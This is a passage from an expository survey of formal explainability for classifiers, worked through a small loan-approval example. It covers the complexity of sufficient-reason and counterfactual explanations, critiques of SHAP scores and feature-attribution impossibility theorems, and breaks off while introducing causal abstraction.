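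Complexity classes group problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with input size. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could get instant answers to NP questions. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

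Let Q be a question and let C₁ and C₂ be two classes of models. C₁ is *strictly more c-interpretable* than C₂ with respect to Q if

- answering Q for models in C₁ is a problem in complexity class K₁,
- answering Q for models in C₂ is hard for complexity class K₂, and
- K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂.

### Three questions about three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues studied three main problems about classifiers with yes-or-no features. In *smallest change*, we decide whether changing at most k features can change the class. In *smallest sufficient reason*, we decide whether the decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features. In *counting completions*, we fix some features and count the inputs with those values that get class 1. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), one change is enough to change the decision, and the smallest sufficient reason has two features, debt and the guarantor.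 If we fix only the steady income, three of the four possible applicants get the loan.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking one proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

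coNP is NP with the yes and no answers swapped, and #P contains problems of counting solutions instead of finding one. Networks are never easier than trees or linear classifiers, which agrees with the common belief. Linear classifiers are easier than trees when the question is about the smallest sufficient reason, but harder when it is about counting.

The lender's scorecard shows why the first two questions are easy to answer for linear classifiers. A program can rank the features by how strongly their present values support the refusal of (1,0,0). The missing guarantor counts for two points, the high debt for one, and the steady income for minus one, because it favours approval. To find the smallest change, the program flips features from the top of this ranking until the decision changes, and here flipping the guarantor is enough. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes features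 in the same order until the refusal is guaranteed. Fixing only the guarantor fails, because income and debt could still supply two points, enough for approval, but fixing the debt as well leaves at most one.

Trees have no such list. A program can quickly check whether a given set of features is sufficient, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features, and nothing in the tree shows which one to try. Counting is easy, however, because each input ends up in exactly one leaf. In the lender's tree, the leaf for applicants with a guarantor covers four applicants and the other approving leaf covers one, so the tree approves five.

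Counting with a scorecard requires a tally of how many applicants have each total. For the lender, one applicant has 0 points, two have 1, two have 2, two have 3 and one has 4, so five reach the threshold of two. The tally stays short when the points are small whole numbers. If each feature's weight has fifty digits, nearly every applicant may have a different total, and the tally becomes as long as the list of applicants. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is easy for linear classifiers with small whole-number weights, and that a fast algorithm can approximate the count even when the weights are large. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can compute or approximate the count for networks.

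These complexity classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, since the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which treats part of the input, such as k, as a small number and studies how running time grows with the rest. They proved that finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, though the theorem doesn't compare 6 layers with 12. The result assumes that the weights don't have too many digits and that a certain hierarchy of parameterized classes doesn't collapse.

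### One decision or all of them

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the comparison to global sufficient reasons, which have to work for every input. These are harder to find than reasons for one decision only when the classifier is linear.

| Smallest sufficient reason | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one decision | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
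| For all decisions | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A classifier has only one minimal global reason, which consists of every feature that ever affects the output. For both trees and networks, a program can therefore find it by testing each feature once. For a network, each test takes one call to a verifier, a tool that proves facts about a network's outputs. The number of minimal sufficient reasons for a single decision can grow roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features.

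For a linear classifier, the hard part is finding out whether a feature ever changes a decision. Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature worth half a point. It never changes a decision, because the other points always add up to a whole number and half a point can't raise a total from one to two. With long, irregular weights, the program has to find out whether any combination of the other features falls just short of the threshold. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

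The global answer is easier to compute for trees and networks partly because a list of every feature that matters contains little information. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study a more useful kind of global explanation, a condition that every input in a given class meets. The lender refuses only applicants who lack a guarantor, so "no guarantor" is a necessary reason for refusal, and anyone who finds a guarantor will be approved. Approval has no informative necessary reason of the simple kind they allow, since applicants can qualify in two quite different ways. The most informative necessary reasons are easy to compute for linear classifiers and decision diagrams, a generalisation of trees, but not for networks.

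### Putting simple models together

Many practical classifiers are ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved that for ensembles of trees or linear classifiers, finding the smallest change is NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as they are for neural networks. Both problems remain hard even when each model is very small, if there are many models.

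Using fewer models helps with trees but not with linear classifiers. With three trees of 100 leaves each, a program can check all one million combinations of leaves, which makes several kinds of explanation tractable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, since it is hard even for a single tree. With linear classifiers, two are enough to make explanation hard. Suppose one approves applicants with at least 1,000 points, the other approves those with at most 1,000, and a loan needs both approvals. Anyone can get a loan only if some set of features is worth exactly 1,000 points, and checking this is subset sum again. The difficulty again depends on weights with many digits, which a real scorecard would rarely have.

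Additive models are another way to combine simple parts. They give each feature its own function, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold:

β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ) ≥ 0

Many researchers consider additive models interpretable because one can plot each feature's contribution separately. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the computation needed to explain these models depends on what values the features can take. If debt falls into one of ten brackets, a program can try all ten to find the largest contribution that debt could make. With the largest and smallest contributions of each feature, it can then find a smallest sufficient reason in much the same way as for a scorecard. This works even if a neural network computes each feature's contribution. If debt can be any amount, finding the network's largest output is itself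 a hard problem. Finding the largest contribution is still easy if the contributions are given by cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces.

The exception is checking whether a feature ever matters, which for splines is easier with continuous values than with discrete ones. Continuous totals pass through every value in between, so any feature whose contribution varies will change some decision, unless all inputs get the same class. With discrete values, such a feature may never change a decision because the totals can jump over the threshold, as in the half-point example.

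Barceló and colleagues' ranking of whole model families is too coarse, because the same additive model can be easy or hard to explain depending on whether the lender records debt in brackets or in pounds.

### Why averages can be easier

The gap between local and global questions also appears with δ-sufficient reasons, which need to preserve the class only with probability δ. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues traced it to three properties of a function v(S). In the global version, v(S) is the probability that two random inputs get the same class if they agree on the features in S. With all eight applicants equally likely, the lender's classifier has these values:

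| Features fixed | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 17/32 |
| x1 alone, or x2 alone | 9/16 |
| x1 and x2 | 5/8 |
| x3 | 13/16 |
| x3 and one other | 7/8 |
| all three | 1 |

The function is *monotonic*, since adding a feature never lowers v. A program can therefore start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as v stays at δ or above. With δ = 0.8, it can drop income (v = 7/8) and then debt (v = 13/16), but it has to keep the guarantor. When no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be dropped either, because v is monotonic, so the set is minimal. The same procedure can fail for a single decision, where fixing another feature may lower the probability.

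If the features are independent, the function is also *supermodular*, which means that a feature adds more to a large set than to a small one. Fixing debt adds 1/32 when nothing else is fixed, 1/16 when income is, and 1/8 when income and the guarantor both are. For contrastive reasons, v(S) is the probability that redrawing the features in S changes the class. This function is *submodular*, so the gains shrink as the set grows. Redrawing debt adds 1/8 to the value of the empty set, 1/16 to that of {x1}, and 1/32 to that of {x1, x3}.

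These two properties help a program find explanations close to the smallest possible. The program starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises v the most. On a fixed dataset with independent features, the resulting contrastive reason is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the dataset's size. The guarantee for sufficient reasons is weaker and depends on how steeply the gains increase. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor for a single decision by a network or tree ensemble, even if the dataset contains just one input.

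If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a program can find a subset-minimal global explanation in polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, because it can calculate v by running the classifier on the data. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that when there are many features, such a dataset covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, so the explanation may miss much of the classifier's logic. They instead assume that the features are independent and that each feature takes every possible value with nonzero probability.

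Their program looks for the set of k features with the highest v. It sends chosen inputs to the classifier and observes the classes, so it needs no access to the classifier's internal logic. The classifier can be written as a weighted sum of simple functions, each depending on a few features. The program estimates the largest terms of this sum from these inputs and classes and uses them to choose the set. With high probability, the v of the chosen set is within ε of the best possible value. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. For yes-or-no features and ε = 0.1, (ck/ε)ᵏ is about 41 million when k is 4 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ when k is 8.

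In tests on neural networks, this program found the best set more often than one that adds features greedily, especially for larger k. Greedy selection can miss interactions between features. If the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is 1, fixing either feature alone may not raise v, so a greedy program may choose neither.

### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the classifiers people use may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the properties that make particular models hard to explain. Others reply that hard problems are often manageable in practice. Calautti and colleagues recommend finding necessary reasons in networks with SAT solvers, which are programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026)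 add that the tree-based models researchers want to explain are often of moderate size, and that solvers have already produced explanations for such models.

Ignatiev and colleagues had more mixed results, since their solver could handle small networks but could not find smallest reasons for pictures of digits. Even where solvers succeed, their success supports formal explanations more than it supports c-interpretability. If a solver can explain a forest of trees as quickly as a single tree, then the forest's higher complexity class is a poor guide to how long an explanation will take.

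The rankings also depend on unproved assumptions. If P equaled NP, Σ₂ᵖ would also equal P, and trees, linear classifiers and networks would tie on every question in the first table except counting. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but a proof seems distant. A June post on Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by two theorists, predicted that anyone attempting a proof would fail even at the much simpler task of showing that satisfiability, the problem SAT solvers work on, has no quadratic-time algorithm.

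Some other lower bounds in the field relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch noted on the same blog in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Any bound on the time needed to compute explanations that assumed the hypothesis has lost that support. The tables above don't depend on it, because a problem can take less than exponential time and still be outside P. The hypothesis was also a reason to believe some of the separations between parameterized classes, which may still hold without it.

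The refutation has not made any explanation faster to compute. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer.

### The computer's work and the reader's

A more basic objection is that c-interpretability measures the computer's effort instead of the reader's. A lookup table for n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ rows, and there are also 2ⁿ sets of features, so a program can test every set in time polynomial in the size of the table. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is therefore in P for lookup tables but NP-complete for decision trees. By this definition, lookup tables are strictly more interpretable than trees for this question, although nobody could read through the table for thirty features. Conversely, anyone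 can read two short scorecards side by side, even though pairs of linear classifiers are computationally hard in general.

Barceló and colleagues present their results as a study of how well a formal notion of interpretability matches the folk wisdom about a subjective one, and they don't claim that theirs is the right notion. In their work on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues likewise distinguish computational interpretability from human-centred understanding. Both replies are fair, but in making them the researchers concede most of the objection. The difficulty of computing explanations still limits which ones a person can receive, and that is worth knowing even if an easily computed explanation turns out to be unreadable.

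Koriche and Bounia account for the reader's limits by restricting an explanation to at most k features. They cite psychological findings that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once, and their method is practical only for small k. But a list of five features doesn't show how the class depends on them, so the reader still has to work that out.

### Choosing the question

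The ranking also changes with the question. Trees and linear classifiers swap ranks from one question to another in the first table, and for linear classifiers, global necessary reasons are easy to find but global sufficient ones are hard. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and say that defining interpretability without relying on particular questions is a challenge for future work.

Arenas and colleagues argue that no single kind of explanation suits every user, and that the most informative answer often combines several. They therefore designed ExplAIner, a language in which users can write their own questions about a classifier, much as they would query a database.

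The language works with partial instances, in which some features have no value. For example, (?,0,0) stands for an applicant with high debt, no guarantor and an unspecified income. ExplAIner can test whether every way of filling in the blanks leads to approval, or whether every way leads to refusal. It can also test whether one partial instance extends another and which of two has more features filled in. To ask for the smallest sufficient reason for refusing (1,0,0), a user asks for a partial instance that

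1. agrees with (1,0,0) wherever it has a value,
2. leads to refusal however one fills in the blanks, and
3. has no more features filled in than any other partial instance that meets the first two conditions.

The answer is (?,0,0).

An earlier language, FOIL, could not express this question even for decision trees, because it could not compare numbers of features. It was also too permissive. For each level of the polynomial hierarchy, the infinite series of complexity classes that includes Σ₂ᵖ, some FOIL question about decision trees is at least as hard as everything in that level. ExplAIner restricts how users can combine conditions. For trees, and for other models where the two tests on partial instances are fast, a computer can answer each yes-or-no question with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. In a part of the language called Opt-FOIL, computing an explanation, such as the smallest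 sufficient reason, takes a polynomial number of calls. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because the tests themselves are hard for them.

With the language, researchers don't have to design a new algorithm for each kind of explanation, but it doesn't rank models overall. A lender choosing between a large tree and a large scorecard would still have to decide whether its applicants are more likely to ask for the shortest reason or for their chances of approval.

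## Explanation as a score for each feature

A sufficient reason either includes a feature or leaves it out. It doesn't rank the features or show that the refused applicant's steady income counted in her favour. Many methods therefore give each feature a number, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

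### The axioms and the formula

Shapley wanted to divide the earnings of a group of players fairly. A *value function* v gives the amount v(S) that each set S of players could earn without the others. For a classifier, the players are features, and v(S) measures the output when one knows only the features in S. Shapley's axioms then require that

- the scores of all the features add up to v(all features) − v(no features),
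- two features have the same score if they add the same amount to every set,
- a feature that adds nothing to any set has a score of zero, and
- if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Only one formula satisfies all four. With n features, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. In words, one reveals the features one at a time, notes how much v changes when i appears, and averages this change over all possible orders. The literature on SHAP often uses a different list of axioms. For example, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* includes consistency, which requires a feature to score higher in a model where it contributes more.

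SHAP's value function is the expected output when the features in S have the instance's values and the others are random. Suppose all eight applicants are equally likely. Before we know anything about the refused applicant (1,0,0), the expected output is 5/8, because the lender approves five of the eight. Learning that she has a steady income raises it to 3/4. Then learning that she has high debt lowers it to 1/2, and learning that she has no guarantor lowers it to 0. The first row of the table shows these changes, and the other rows show the changes when we learn the same facts in different orders.

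| Order of revealing | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor | +1/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| income, guarantor, debt | +1/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| debt, income, guarantor | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| debt, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| guarantor, income, debt | +1/4 | −1/2 | −3/8 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 |
| Average (SHAP score) | +1/12 | −7/24 | −5/12 |

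The scores add up to −5/8, the difference between this applicant's output, 0, and the average output, 5/8. Income has a nonzero score even though it isn't in any minimal sufficient reason for the refusal. This is because income makes no difference once we know about the debt and the missing guarantor, but in some orders it comes earlier and raises the expected output.

### The value function is a choice

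The axioms determine the scores only once v is chosen. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* warns that SHAP scores depend on the background distribution, from which the unknown features are drawn. In the earlier case of independent features, nine in ten applicants have a steady income and nine in ten have low debt. If half have a guarantor, the refused applicant's scores become +0.03 for income, −0.645 for debt and −0.29 for the guarantor, so debt now counts more than twice as much as the guarantor.

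Another option is to fill in the unknown features from a single *baseline* input. If the baseline is the approved neighbour (1,1,0), debt scores −1 and the other features score 0. These scores are a good answer to "Why me and not my neighbour?" If the baseline is (1,1,1), debt and the guarantor score −1/2 each. If the baseline is (0,0,0), every score is zero, because the lender refuses that applicant too.

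When features are correlated, their scores depend on which expectation is used. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a steady income and also records whether the applicant has payslips, which always matches the income column but plays no part in the decision. Half of all applicants have both. Under a *conditional* expectation, having payslips implies having a steady income, so for an approved applicant each feature scores 1/4. An *interventional* expectation varies the two columns separately, so income scores 1/2 and payslips score 0. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that SHAP can keep giving importance to such a redundant feature. The conditional score is reasonable for someone guessing the decision from partial information, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether changing only the payslips would change the decision.

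### A relevant feature that scores zero

*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) describes a more serious problem than an irrelevant feature receiving a small score. In the paper's example, a college uses a model to predict how many extra-curricular activities each student does, based on whether the student is an honours student, whether the student's household is urban, and whether the student studies humanities, arts or sciences. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households, seven for arts students from urban households, and none for those studying humanities or sciences.

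Consider an honours student of science from an urban household. The prediction is 1, and honours status alone guarantees it. Changing the household or the field makes no difference, so honours status is the only relevant feature. But Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, calculate these SHAP scores:

| Feature | SHAP score | Relevant? |
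|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | yes |
| Urban household | +1/12 | no |
| Field of study | −1/2 | no |

Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel out across the six orders in which the features can be learned. The average prediction for all twelve possible students is 17/12, and learning first that the student is an honours student lowers it to 1. But if we already know that the student studies science, the expected prediction is 1/2, and learning about honours status raises it to 1. The field scores −1/2 because arts students who aren't honours students have large predictions that raise the average, and learning that this student studies science rules those students out.

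Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked for milder cases in which an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one. They found this in 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%) to a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and in 16.8% of inputs to another published tree. For five decision-diagram classifiers they built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the instances tested. All these figures assume that every input is equally likely. In the lender's classifier, by contrast, every relevant feature outscores every irrelevant one for all eight applicants.

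### Is the score wrong, or the question?

The obvious defence of SHAP scores is that they describe something different from sufficient reasons. A SHAP score measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over the orders in which one might learn the features. The field of study does change the expected number of activities, and the definition doesn't guarantee that a feature with a score of zero is unnecessary.

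Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this defence and reject it. They can't see how the scores could have a meaning that wouldn't mislead people when the decisive feature scores zero. They also quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who first developed this use of Shapley values, as promising that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would score zero. The two sides use *influence* differently. Shapley's third axiom assigns zero only to a feature that never changes v, but the field of study changes v even though it can't change this student's prediction.

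The defence justifies the scores but not the way people usually read them. The field's score of −1/2 helps explain why this student's prediction is below average, but anyone who uses it to work out what would change the prediction will reach the wrong conclusion.

Some of the irrelevant features with large scores are also less troubling than they seem judging by the percentages alone. For one patient whom the meningitis tree classifies as having the disease, the absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, is irrelevant but scores −0.143, while the relevant features vomiting and place of residence score only 0.045 each. The tree diagnoses some other patients from petechiae alone, so the absence of petechiae plausibly counts against the diagnosis here, just as the steady income counted against refusing the loan. A doctor may well want to know that, but a minimal sufficient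 reason leaves it out.

Another complaint is that the example treats class labels as numbers. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 were only names for classes, their average would be meaningless. The college scenario avoids this problem by making them counts. But if the output is changed to a yes-or-no answer to "Does the model predict exactly one activity?", it depends only on honours status. Honours status then scores 1/2 and the other two features score 0, so the example is no longer a counterexample.

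In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) acknowledge that critics could call their classifiers "somewhat artificial" for this reason, and respond with models that predict quantities. One model has two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2, and outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α if x2 = 1, where α is any number except zero. For the input (1,1), the only relevant feature is x1, but it scores 0, while x2 scores α. The irrelevant feature's score can therefore be arbitrarily large. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the problem to continuous models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

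These examples answer the complaint about labels, though their designers chose the outputs to make the effects cancel. The meningitis tree, which has only two classes, is better evidence about models built for other purposes. For one patient, place of residence is relevant but scores exactly 0. Coma and gender are irrelevant and have nonzero scores, but these are −0.0003 and 0.0004, which a doctor would hardly notice.

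Other replies defend SHAP on its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rely on SHAP. They are right about popularity, but conclusions about average effects may survive such a reassessment even if conclusions about what determined a single prediction don't.

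A third standard counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the prediction target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP for giving nonzero scores to *suppressor* variables, which have no such association. Suppose a model estimates fever from the room temperature and a skin sensor that is affected by it. Room temperature is unrelated to fever, but a good model uses it to correct the sensor reading. A score of zero would correctly reflect that room temperature is unrelated to fever, but would wrongly suggest that the model ignores it.

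### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function. Theirs is

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now contributes only when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. An irrelevant feature never does this, so it always scores 0, and every relevant feature has a positive score. Renaming the classes doesn't change the scores, because the function never averages the classes. For the college's student, honours status scores 1 and the other features score 0.

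The refused applicant's corrected scores are 0 for income, 1/2 for debt and 1/2 for the guarantor. For the applicant (0,0,0), whose refusal has the minimal sufficient reasons {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, the scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. These scores sensibly measure how much each feature helps to guarantee the refusal. But corrected scores are never negative, because adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient. They therefore can't show that the first applicant's income counted in her favour, and showing such effects was one reason for wanting scores.

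The corrected value function resembles one that database researchers use to measure how much each recorded fact contributes to an answer. The database version gives a set of facts the value 1 if the answer follows from them and 0 otherwise. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, argue that Shapley's axioms are much less compelling here, because only two of the four yield clearly desirable properties. For example, the sum of two such functions can give a set the value 2, which no yes-or-no question can produce. They prefer to score a fact by the minimal sets that contain it, with weights that depend on each set's size, and they suggest adapting this approach to repair SHAP. Scoring features this way by minimal sufficient reasons would make the guarantor count twice as much as income for (0,0,0), whereas it counts four times as much under the corrected scores. Both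 methods give irrelevant features zero, so relevance alone doesn't determine the scores of the relevant features.

Calculating corrected scores exactly would take far too long for most models, since the number of sets doubles with each feature. The program nuSHAP therefore estimates them:

1. It picks a random order of the features.
2. It adds them one at a time, and gives one point to the feature that makes the set sufficient.
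3. It repeats this for many orders and divides each feature's points by the number of orders.

In the experiments, nuSHAP used enough orders to keep the error below 0.0015 with a probability of at least 98.5%.

Testing whether a set is sufficient can be slow. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, and counts a set as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features has the same class. The time this takes grows only with the number of features times the sample size. But if the sample contained every applicant except (1,1,0), nuSHAP would treat the lack of a guarantor as sufficient for the refusal of (1,0,0). The guarantor would then score 1 and debt 0, although debt is relevant. The corrected scores are therefore guaranteed not to mislead only about the sample.

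Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP program on 50 instances from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 pictures of handwritten digits. They gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had used. They compared the feature rankings with a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The mean overlap was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for census data on adults, 0.05 for an insurance dataset and 0.00 for the digits. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, but was slower on some small datasets.

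Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results. That claim is too strong for the iris data, although some overlap was inevitable with only four features. The disagreement on larger datasets matters to anyone who uses SHAP scores to find relevant features. It doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about averages, because nuSHAP doesn't measure them. The result for digits is also hard to interpret, since nuSHAP's test of sufficiency over 784 pixels used about 2,900 samples.

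### The same score for opposite behaviour

A person might accept that SHAP scores describe averages and still hope to learn something practical from them, such as whether more savings would help an application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such hopes can fail for a large family of methods. Their theorem covers every method with these two properties:

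- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output for the instance minus its average output over the baseline distribution.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP has both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the instance.

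Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only on their savings, s, which range from 0 to 10 thousand pounds, with all amounts equally common. If the score is s, an applicant with 5 thousand pounds scores 5, which is also the average, so completeness gives savings an attribution of 0. If the score is 10 − s, the attribution is again 0. The explanation for this applicant is therefore the same whether more savings raise or lower the score.

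The attribution can also change while the model stays the same near the applicant. If the first model is unchanged between 4 and 6 thousand pounds but its scores are raised enough everywhere else, the average rises and the attribution becomes negative, even though saving a little more would still help. Changing the model's values far from the applicant can produce any attribution, whatever the model does nearby. This is the main step of the proof. Linearity extends it to models with many features, because one can consider a model that depends on only one of them.

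The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the instance, with some of the baseline distribution outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the instance with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. The lender's three yes-or-no features aren't continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete features with more than a few values.

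Now let a user choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the instance, using only the attributions. *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the user correctly keeps it. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the user correctly rejects the first. Whatever rule the user follows,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

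A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin does equally well. The theorem therefore rules out any general guarantee that these attributions show whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature affects the output at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew such a conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

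The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of one-feature curves with random coefficients. The sign of the attribution did not match the direction of the curve with a probability between 25% and 50%. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and compared the attributions with the effects of varying one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, which measure the model's slope at the instance, and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

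### Ways around the theorems

Later researchers have looked for conditions under which scores are more reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for scores for groups. The lender, for example, could score "income and debt both in order" as a unit, since neither helps an applicant without the other. However, Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to changes in groups of features, so grouping alone doesn't avoid it.

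*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, unless the features' causal effects differ enough. In its tests, two features with equal effects swapped places about half the time. When the effects differed by 0.10, they still swapped 48% of the time under one version of SHAP and 34% under another.

Counterfactual explanations have a similar limitation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that they give no information about a continuous model without a further guarantee, such as stability. Knowing that the new class persists as one feature continues to rise is not enough.

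Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output changes no faster than the inputs, this test detects a sensitive model over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The refused applicant needs only three runs, one for each feature.

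## Explanation as a map of the classifier's internal steps

Sufficient reasons, counterfactuals and SHAP scores depend only on which output the classifier gives for each input. An engineer who must repair the lender's program also needs to know its internal logic. Verbal definitions, such as the one by Gambhir and colleagues, often mention a model's inner workings but provide no test of whether a description of them is correct. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, have proposed such tests.

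### Two circuits with the same truth table

Suppose the lender could run either of two small circuits. Circuit A follows the formula as written. It computes h = x1 ∧ x2 and then outputs h ∨ x3. Circuit B computes p = x1 ∨ x3 and q = x2 ∨ x3, and then outputs p ∧ q. B checks whether the applicant has a steady income or a guarantor, checks whether the applicant has low debt or a guarantor, and approves if both are true.

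| Applicant | h in circuit A | p and q in circuit B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both circuits compute κ, so every definition that depends only on κ treats them alike.

The difference matters when someone changes the program. Suppose a new law forbids lenders to consider guarantors. In circuit A, the engineer can disconnect x3 from the final gate, which leaves x1 ∧ x2. In circuit B, x3 feeds two gates. If the lender runs B but the engineer believes it runs A, she will look for one connection to cut. If she cuts only the connection from x3 to p, the circuit computes x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) and still approves the applicant (1,0,1) because of the guarantor.

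### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. They build on definitions by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, the same Halpern whose account of causes Miller recommends. The basic idea is that if a network really follows an algorithm's steps, then interfering with a step in the algorithm and with the matching part of the network should have the same effect. (Mechanist philosophers of science similarly hold that to explain a system is to describe its parts and how they produce its behaviour.)

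The algorithm and the network are both *causal models*, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. An *intervention* overrides a rule and sets the variable by hand. An *alignment* between the two models has two components:

- a group of network variables for each variable in the algorithm, where no group is empty, no two groups overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group
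- a translation for each group, which turns the group's values into a value of the algorithm's variable

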